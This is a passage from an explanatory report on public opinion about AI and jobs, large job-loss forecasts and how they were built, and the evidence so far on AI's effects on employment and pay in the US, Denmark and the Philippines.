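Poll results differ partly because the polls offer different answer options. Many people choose a middle answer if they can, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both had a middle option. In Quinnipiac's question about daily life, which had none, 34% expected more good than harm. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys Roser compared.

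### The income gap is narrowing

Poorer Americans are more likely to expect harm from AI in their daily lives, but Quinnipiac University's two polls show richer households catching up.

| Household income | More harm than good, April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 60% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 46% | 55% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37% | 55% |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% |

The results for individual income groups are less precise than the overall figure, which has a margin of error of 3.3 points in the 2026 poll. Still, opinion hardly changed in the poorest group but worsened in the other three. Fox News also found that better-off voters viewed AI more favourably, with 54% of those in households earning at least $100,000 liking it, compared with 43% of all voters.

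Answers to the other questions differed less by income. In March 2026, 72% of the poorest group and 63% of the richest expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities, and 62% of each group expected it to do more harm than good in education. The gap on daily life may partly reflect who uses AI. Among employed people, 62% in the richest households used it for work, compared with 11% in the poorest. The poll cannot show whether using AI makes people approve of it or whether people who already approve are more likely to use it.

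Gyauch-Lewis and Moran cited a poll with a similar income split to argue that AI makes workers poorer. Such a split shows who expects to lose, but not whether any of them have lost income.

### Do people think AI weakens thinking?

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that AI would diminish the youngest generation's "ability to think for themselves". It found that 54% were very concerned and 29% somewhat concerned. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers, and concern did not rise or fall steadily with income. The question offered only degrees of concern, so respondents could not answer that AI might help young people think.

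People also raise the worry when the question doesn't mention it, though less often. In February 2026, Change Research asked 1,741 voters to describe in their own words how AI would change things (*Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*). About one in five of those who answered raised job loss and economic displacement, the most common theme. Misinformation came second, and the decline of skills and critical thinking was the third main theme.

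People judge their own thinking much more favourably than other people's. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults. In that survey, 55% were not confident that others would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Among people who used AI chatbots, 42% said that AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. But 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

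Chatbot users may be mistaking better performance with AI for better thinking. Users who felt that AI was making them duller may also have stopped using it, so they would not be among those who answered.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew reported that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to the views of voters who elect the other 32 parliaments. The Pew question is also about general feelings, so the results do not show how many people expect AI to make them poorer or less able to think.

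### Expecting harm is not the same as suffering it

Polls can show how common an expectation is and whether it is spreading, but the fact that 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs is not evidence that any jobs have been lost. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that, according to research, AI causes job losses far less often than people think.

Most workers do not expect to lose their own jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. This is consistent with the 70% who expected fewer opportunities overall. If AI removed one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict a fall even though nine in ten workers would be right to feel safe.

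The increase in worry may not come from experience of AI either. Amodei's warning about office jobs appeared between the two Quinnipiac polls, so people may have been repeating what they had heard. They may also be blaming AI for a job market they already disliked. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans say key financial milestones are harder* (2026) reports that 64% of adults think it is harder for young people to find a job than for their parents' generation, up from 39% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

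### Are politicians ignoring public worry?

The contrast between politicians and the public is clearest in the United States. Chueri and Törnberg list it among the countries where speakers lean strongly towards describing AI as an opportunity, yet 61% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities. In the same poll, 74% of Americans, including 59% of Republicans, said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

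Chueri and Törnberg cite other surveys in which people supported slowing technological change or regulating its effects. They think the public may be more uneasy than parties' positions reflect, but they do not claim to have proved it, because the surveys and the speeches cover different countries and periods. In addition, people who ask for more regulation may be thinking of deepfakes or privacy rather than their jobs.

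Worry about AI may not affect many people's votes, in which case politicians have little reason to spend time on it. Some politicians who call for investment may share the public's expectation that AI will destroy jobs, and see investment as the best way to create new ones.

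## Where do the large job-loss forecasts come from?

Most of the large numbers in this debate started with experts, or more recently AI models, judging which tasks or occupations a machine could take over. Researchers then counted the workers involved. Forecasting job losses from that count also requires assumptions about how many employers will adopt the technology, how much time it will save, and how customers will respond to lower prices. Some of the best-known estimates leave these factors out. Amodei's forecast is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it.

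### ChatGPT and the 97 million jobs

The "nearly 100 million" figure in Sanders's report is 97 million before rounding, and it depends on judgements made by ChatGPT. Senate HELP Committee minority staff took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from the O\*NET database. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether, within ten years, AI could automate each task not at all, with a person in the loop, partially, or fully. The question covered robots and other automated machines as well as chatbots.

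The staff then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. This gave estimated losses of 3.3 million jobs for fast food and counter workers (89%) and 1.3 million for registered nurses (40%).

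The staff do not explain how they convert scores to percentages, which is the step that matters most. The method they describe has no step for the cost of the technology, the pace of adoption, extra demand or new kinds of work. They call the result "one potential future", in which corporations push ahead aggressively.

The ratings are also unstable. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had a model rate tasks without giving it any evidence. Changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the rating of more than 20% of tasks. Giving the model news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do reduced that share to below 1.6%. Ratings made without evidence were also far above the observed use of AI in many industries, though this is a weaker objection to a ten-year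 forecast, since use may catch up.

The choice of model can matter even more. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three models applied the same scoring rules, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. A difference that large would turn an estimate of 97 million jobs into 27 million. Three newer models agreed much more closely in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used a different scoring method. Each scored about 43% of tasks at zero, and their average scores for the remaining tasks ranged from 52 to 60.

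Models that agree can still be wrong, because they may all make the same error about what AI can do. That error could make the estimate too high or too low. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that newer models rated tasks as more exposed than older models did, so repeating the Sanders exercise today might produce a number above 97 million.

### The 47% estimate

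Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and nine characteristics of each occupation, such as the dexterity, originality and persuasion it requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations with a probability of at least 70% employed 47% of American workers.

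Many people took this to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. Osborne and Frey replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), "Our study wasn't even a prediction". They had estimated how many jobs could technically be automated, and stated in the original paper that they were not trying to estimate how many employers would actually automate. But they also suggested a period of "perhaps a decade or two" and described high-probability occupations as likely to be automated "relatively soon", so the misreading was understandable.

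*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) traces several problems to the original 70 labels. The experts classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and giving advice. They also assumed that all the necessary data would be available, even though gathering information is a large part of many jobs. The statistical model reproduced the experts' labels well, but this showed only that the labels were consistent with one another.

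The OECD later estimated that 14% of jobs in its member countries were at high risk of automation, meaning a risk above 70%. It used a survey of individual workers, which can capture differences between people in the same occupation. Much of the gap between this estimate and the 47% figure also depends on the threshold for high risk. Osborne and Frey point out that the OECD put another 32% of jobs at a risk of 50–70%. A 50% threshold would have raised its estimate to 46%.

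Mass unemployment did not follow the forecasts. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half, so the OECD's risk scores were useful for ranking occupations. By contrast, Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's scores did not improve predictions of US employment changes from 2013 to 2018 once researchers accounted for how routine each occupation was.

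### Exposure scores, a bank's forecast and Amodei's judgement

Sanders's staff built on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 OpenAI-led study by Eloundou and colleagues. The study counted a task as exposed to language models if software could halve the time it takes. It estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

Some exposure scores cannot be converted into a number of jobs. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one by Felten and colleagues in which the average occupation scores zero and the others range from −2.67 to 1.53. This score ranks occupations by exposure but doesn't measure how much of their work AI could do.

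*How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, covers displacement as well as exposure. The bank estimates that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation and that AI could automate 25% of US working hours. But it expects AI to displace only 6–7% of US workers over about ten years and to raise the unemployment rate by 0.6 percentage points. Sanders's staff cite the 300 million as a possible "worldwide loss" of jobs, which treats an exposure figure as a forecast of job losses.

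Goldman's economists got from 25% of hours to 6–7% of workers by forecasting that AI would raise labour productivity by 15%, then applying the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses, Fortune (2026) reported in January. By July their estimate had risen to 9%, or 15 million workers. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* gives the rule behind it: each 1% gain in productivity from technology has tended to raise the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years. For a 15% gain, that comes to 7.5 percentage points, so the rule alone does not produce the 9%.

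Displaced workers may also find other jobs. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists, calculates that 5% more job creation would absorb everyone AI displaces. That would be 1.5 million extra jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade.

Amodei gave Axios a range of outcomes and a time frame, but no calculation that others could check or rerun with different assumptions. He knows more than most economists about what unreleased AI models can do. That helps him predict what AI will be capable of, but it helps much less in predicting how quickly employers will reorganise or customers will respond.

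| Estimate | Who judged what AI or machines could do | What the number counts | How the estimate gets from capability to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs (2013) | Machine-learning researchers, extended by a statistical model | Workers in occupations at least 70% likely to be automatable | It does not |
| 80% of US workers (2023) | People and an AI model | Workers with at least 10% of their tasks exposed | It does not |
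| 97 million US jobs (2025) | GPT-4.1 | Jobs replaced within ten years | An unexplained conversion |
| 6–7%, later 9%, of US workers (2026) | Economists at Goldman Sachs | Workers displaced over about ten years | A productivity forecast and a historical relationship |
| 10–20% unemployment (2025) | Amodei | People out of work within one to five years | No published calculation |

### From exposure to employment: a worked example

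Suppose an occupation has one million workers, who spend 60% of their time on exposed tasks. Employers adopt AI for half of that work, and it saves 30% of the time:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.09

If AI saves 9% of working time in an occupation with 1 million workers, work that took 100 hours takes 91, so output per worker rises by about 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.10). If customers buy no more than before, the occupation needs about 910,000 workers, a loss of 90,000 jobs. Someone who mistook the occupation's 60% exposure to AI for a forecast of job losses would expect a loss of 600,000.

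Customers may buy more if the price falls. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. Let A be the new output per worker divided by the old, here 1.10, and suppose that prices fall in line with it, to 1/A of their old level. Sales are then A^e times as large. Each worker produces A times as much, so:

new employment ÷ old employment = A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

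| Price elasticity (e) | Change in sales | Change in employment | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −9% | About 910,000 |
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% | About 953,000 |
| 1 | +10% | None | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | +15.4% | +4.9% | About 1,049,000 |

The same technology can therefore shrink one occupation and enlarge another. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap returns become, so e is probably low for tax preparation. But e may be much higher for custom software, which many small firms want but cannot afford. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which AI that helps workers lowers costs, which increases demand enough to raise employment.

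Larger time savings make both the possible job losses and the possible job gains larger. If employers used AI for all the exposed tasks and it cut the time spent on them by 80%, it would save 48% of all working time. Employment would then fall by about 28% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 39% with an elasticity of 1.5.

### What the formula leaves out

Prices may not fall as far as the formula assumes. Firms with few competitors can keep the savings as profit, and wages are only part of a product's cost. If wages make up half the cost, a 10% rise in output per worker lowers the price by only about 4.5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 2.5% instead of rising by 4.9%.

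The formula also leaves out timing and differences between workers. Employers may cut jobs this year while new customers arrive over the next five years, or they may stop hiring beginners while keeping experienced staff. The formula covers only one occupation, so it doesn't count new kinds of work elsewhere.

The formula's most serious omission is the case where AI does the whole job. Extra demand creates jobs in the formula only because each extra sale still requires some human work. If AI saved 99% of working time, A would be 100, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the formula would predict ten times as many workers. But if AI saved 100%, the occupation would need no workers, however many customers it had.

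Horses are the standard example. Demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but engines could do everything a carthorse did, so they met the extra demand. Amodei's calmer argument in May 2026 relied on people keeping a tenth of each job, but the "general labor substitute" he had described in January would eventually do that tenth as well.

### Do past errors discredit today's forecasts?

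People who doubt the warnings often point out that earlier ones failed. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, treated the 47% as a forecast of jobs eliminated over 20 years and declared it wrong after nine. The record since 2013 is a good reason to distrust anyone who converts exposure directly into job losses.

Past employment growth is much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly everything a worker does. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others for people to do when demand grew, but such AI would leave few. Frey and Osborne also underestimated some of AI's future abilities. They thought that jobs requiring a high degree of creative or social intelligence were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two, and noted that chat programs had failed to pass for human in an annual contest. Within ten years, AI models were writing essays and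 holding fluent conversations.

This reply removes an objection to the forecasts but does not support any particular number or date. A forecaster still has to show that AI will do whole jobs, that it will cost less than the workers, and that employers will adopt it in time. Economists disagree about this, even within MIT. According to the Miami Herald, Neil Thompson expects slow adoption and mostly partial automation, while his colleague Daron Acemoglu expects a net loss of routine jobs within five years. Amodei's forecast period ends in May 2030, five years before the one used by Sanders's staff.

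## Has AI reduced employment or pay so far?

By late 2026, researchers had found no large loss of jobs to AI in the United States or Denmark, the countries with the most detailed studies. The best evidence of harm is that employers have hired unusually few Americans in their early twenties in occupations such as software development and customer service. AI is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Studies of AI's effect on pay have produced conflicting results. Unemployment has not reached the 10–20% that Amodei described, although more than three years of his forecast period remain.

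### Young Americans in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. The August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026. It groups occupations by exposure to AI and workers by age, then compares how employment has changed in each group since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

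Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the paper in August 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people losing or leaving jobs.

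The 19% measures how far employment of young workers in the exposed group has fallen behind that in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Suppose each group had 100 young workers in 2022 and the less exposed group now has 110. A 19% gap then means the exposed group has 89, a fall of 11%. If the less exposed group had grown to 123, the same gap would leave the exposed group with about 100 workers, almost no change. The 16% that Sanders cited as a fall in employment was also a relative figure, from the November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

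A gap like this could arise simply because the firms that employ many young programmers had a bad few years. To remove shocks to individual firms, the researchers compare exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. In simplified form, their model for each age group is:

log(expected headcount) = usual size of the exposure group at this firm + change across the whole firm this month + change across the whole exposure group this month

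They report the last term as their result. If a bank loses a big customer and hires 10% fewer young people for every kind of job, the middle term accounts for the fall. But the method cannot remove the effect of a shock that hits jobs exposed to AI harder than other jobs in the same firm. If higher interest rates lead the bank to cancel a software project, it will hire fewer young programmers but as many young cashiers as before, and the difference will look like an effect of AI.

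Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore ran further checks, and the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, when they accounted for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates, and when they used other measures of AI exposure. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause.

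Other checks weaken the case. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, so part of it may reflect a poor job market for graduates in general. Some of the groups were already diverging before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The three economists call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not present them as estimates of what AI has caused.

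*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the comparison using the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It measures how young people's employment changed in highly exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracts the same measure for older workers. The result is −0.127, a gap of roughly 12–13%. But the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. They fell behind because employment in the comparison groups changed.

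### Why the national figures have hardly moved

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effects across the whole labour market. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should employ a shrinking share of workers. The lab's first results, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, showed that the labour market was mostly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The lab has since repeated the analysis, and EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the version of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

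This is compatible with the payroll findings, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce. If they make up a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers its total employment by about 2%. Ordinary hiring and turnover could easily hide a change of that size.

Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, which suggests a weaker economy for everyone. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater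 exposure, especially among young workers. The choice of exposure measure may explain some of the disagreement. The SIEPR comparison uses an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Kaymak also found that unemployment rose because people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing or leaving jobs any faster than before. This fits the payroll evidence of weak hiring.

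Both comparisons leave out graduates who have never had a job, because the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) includes them by counting recent graduates whatever work they are looking for. It covers June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and AI use at work might by then have become common enough to matter.

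They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures exclude people who want a job but have stopped searching. Including them raised graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points in general, but still showed no significant increase in 2026. However, a monthly survey reaches few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

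### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores identify the jobs where AI could be useful, but not the employers who use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected this information in Denmark by surveying workers with the national statistics office. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

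Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users at workplaces that did not encourage it. Users without such encouragement earned about 4% more. It would be easy to conclude that AI raises pay, but these people had earned more before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore compare changes over time:

effect = (users' earnings after − before) − (non-users' earnings after − before)

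The effect on earnings, calculated this way, is close to zero. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average gain or loss of more than 2%, or 800 kroner for someone earning 40,000 kroner a month. Hours did not change measurably either. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and people who said AI saved them over an hour a day. When the researchers asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

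They also compared workplaces. Those that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or shed workers at a different rate from the others, and again the researchers can rule out an effect on total hours above 2%. Denmark has had its own decline in young workers in exposed occupations. Their share of employment, about 8% at the start, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. At workplaces that encouraged AI, the estimates allow for an extra fall of at most about 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged it, AI adoption could explain at most

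0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or under a quarter of the decline.

This is the best evidence against the idea that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment, but the method cannot detect anything that affected both groups of firms equally. If managers everywhere stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, firms with and without chatbots would show the same fall. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible explanation. They think other effects on non-users are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users also reported no change in earnings.

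The Danish records also end in 2024, and even at the workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, only 28% of workers used them daily. The study is therefore weak evidence about firms that give whole projects to AI agents in 2026.

American studies of firms that adopted AI are more recent but less complete. SIEPR cites research by Ara Kharazian and colleagues at Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Employment at Ramp's clients grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, and the firms that spent the most per employee drove the increase. Firms that are doing well can afford both more software and more staff, so AI may not have caused the growth. Technology firms also make up a larger share of Ramp's clients than of the economy as a whole.

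Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, by contrast, found that firms that adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly. They identified those firms from job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which Humlum and Vestergaard doubt are a good measure of everyday chatbot use. Both American findings could be true, since a firm can grow while hiring fewer junior staff.

Only 5% of US firms say that AI has changed their employment, and as many report gains as losses, according to Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR. Companies that announce redundancies increasingly name AI as a reason, but announcements are a poor way to count displaced workers. Some of these companies are cutting jobs to free up cash to invest in AI, and others are reversing earlier over-hiring. In both cases a manager can truthfully mention AI even though it hasn't taken over anyone's tasks.

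### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It projects today's white-collar employment from the growth between 2005 and 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article by Irwin and Brown (2026). The projection is about 33.4 million jobs, and the actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million.

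White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place". They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

The 1.5 million shortfall is the gap between the actual number of jobs and a projection of the 2005 to 2019 trend. The projection covers about seven years, from the end of 2019 to late 2026, so a trend with about 215,000 fewer new jobs a year would eliminate the shortfall. A trend fitted to different years could easily differ by that much. The projection also assumes that whatever drove the earlier growth, such as population growth and the spread of university education, would have continued at the same pace.

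Even a perfect trend line would not isolate AI's effect, because the shortfall includes the effects of every other change since 2019. The shortfall also does not mean that 1.5 million people are out of work. Some people who would have taken office jobs are working elsewhere, and others may be studying or have retired. The outright fall of 700,000 does not depend on a trend line, but it began only five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few employers had had time to reorganise work around it.

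The researchers also found that, in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This is consistent with the payroll data, and a general slump in hiring would not explain it.

### Call centres: shrinking worldwide, growing in the Philippines

Customer service is an obvious use for chatbots, and it is one of the occupations in which the American payroll data show a marked decline in employment among young workers. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that call center employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

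The decline in call-centre jobs started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose along with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing suggests that AI is a cause, although websites and apps that let customers solve problems themselves would have a similar effect.

Revelio also followed workers who left. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who moved went into technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7–13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So the decline of an occupation can reduce people's income even if they never become unemployed.

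The trend is reportedly the opposite in the Philippines, one of the main locations for outsourced call centres. Contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, according to national industry association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg also reported in Fortune's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call-centre employment overseas was still growing.

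Employment in one country can grow while the world total shrinks, particularly if companies in rich countries are moving work there. The Philippine figure also includes business process work such as back-office administration, while Revelio counts only call centres. The association's figure stops at the end of 2025, and Revelio's steepest fall came in the most recent quarter. The association has lowered its best-case target for the wider outsourcing industry in 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The economist J.C. Punongbayan notes in *The Straits Times* that the old target needed annual growth of 9.6%, so the change may partly correct excessive optimism. Punongbayan adds that the industry might have grown faster without AI.

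### Other explanations for weak hiring of graduates

Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. AI is one of several possible explanations, but the timing counts against it. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those dates, so ChatGPT could not have started that decline. One of the papers is *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated Before ChatGPT*, by Morgan Frank and colleagues.

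**Interest rates** matter because employers pay to train new graduates now and benefit later, which is less attractive when borrowing is expensive. But rates don't easily explain the later part of the decline. The Federal Reserve started cutting them in September 2024, and the gap in the payroll data kept growing. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for rates and other factors, the fall among entry-level workers became noticeable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more widely used.

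**Pandemic over-hiring** can explain why technology companies stopped recruiting in 2022 and 2023. Freezing recruitment is the easiest way to shrink without dismissing anyone, and it mostly affects newcomers. But this correction should end once firms are back to the size they want. Over-hiring also explains a return to the old trend better than a drop well below it, unless firms cut too far or the trend has changed.

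**Remote work** makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues, so it reduces the value of hiring them. SIEPR cites evidence that after the pandemic, employers shifted towards hiring experienced people in occupations suited to remote work. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was higher where remote work was available. Still, the payroll gap remains after controls for remote work.

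**Tax changes** mainly affected software. From 2022, American companies had to deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of at once. A company that took in $1 million and spent all of it on American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 even though it had made no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. The rule may well have reduced hiring of programmers, but it can hardly explain a gap that remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and that widened after the rule ended.

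**Offshoring** fits some of the evidence better. If American companies move customer service to Manila, young Americans lose openings while Philippine employment grows, and both have happened. Offshoring also hits jobs exposed to AI hardest, because work done on a screen is easier to send abroad and to automate. But moving a job abroad does not reduce the number of jobs worldwide, so offshoring alone cannot explain the fall that Revelio found.

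None of these explanations covers the whole period. Interest rates and over-hiring are more convincing than AI for 2022 and 2023, but AI becomes more plausible from 2024 onwards. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is fair as a judgment about whether AI is the cause, but the weak position of young workers in jobs exposed to AI is much better established, because it appears in both payroll records and household surveys.

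### Hours and pay

Employers can respond to AI by hiring fewer people, offering fewer hours or paying less per hour. If a firm cut everyone's hours by a tenth, its number of employees would stay the same, so a study that counted only jobs would not detect the cut. Humlum and Vestergaard measured employment, hours and hourly wages separately and found no effect on any of them.

| Study | Period and comparison | Employment or hours | Pay |
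|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026, by age and exposure | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind their peers | Adjustment through employment, not base pay |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark to December 2024, users and non-users | No average effect on hours above 2% | No average effect on earnings above 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Occupations before and after ChatGPT | – | Earnings rose in highly exposed occupations |
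| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations, 2015–2025, by observed AI use | No detectable effect on employment | Weaker real pay growth in high-use occupations |

The last two studies in the table disagree about pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's launch. Weak hiring of beginners could produce part of such a rise without anyone being paid more. For example, a team of five senior staff on $100,000 each and five juniors on $50,000 each has an average salary of $75,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to $81,250.

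Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reach the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They classify occupations by how much people use Claude for them. In high-use occupations, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, with the greatest losses among low-paid workers. They think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

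Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large should also appear in other data, but the payroll study found that employers had adjusted employment rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok also have only two or three years of data from after the change they are trying to measure. Their result is a reason to keep studying low-paid workers, whom studies of programmers and accountants don't cover, but it is not yet good evidence that AI has lowered pay.

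### Who is missing from the data

The detailed evidence covers employees, mostly in rich countries. Freelance translators and illustrators don't appear in ADP's records unless a client puts them on the payroll, and their fees may fall without them losing a job. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. People generally need recent earnings to make a claim, so this source misses graduates who never got a first job, the group the payroll findings suggest is most affected.

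SIEPR mentions research from the United Kingdom that also finds weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Much less is known about poorer countries, where many people work informally and are not on any payroll. Exposed jobs are a small share of employment there, but the ILO, as Revelio notes, has found that they are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people reach secure work. An effect that is small nationally could therefore be large for these groups. The Philippine industry totals do not show how many applicants failed to get a first job or which employers use AI.

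## Does AI make workers and economies more productive?

AI makes people faster at many tasks. But by late 2026 few firms had measured a large gain in output per worker, and economists disagreed about whether AI had affected US productivity as a whole. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls productivity growth the most important determinant of long-run increases in living standards. Anyone who claims that AI will make people poorer therefore has to explain either why it won't raise productivity or why most people won't share in the gains.

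### Customer support: beginners gained most

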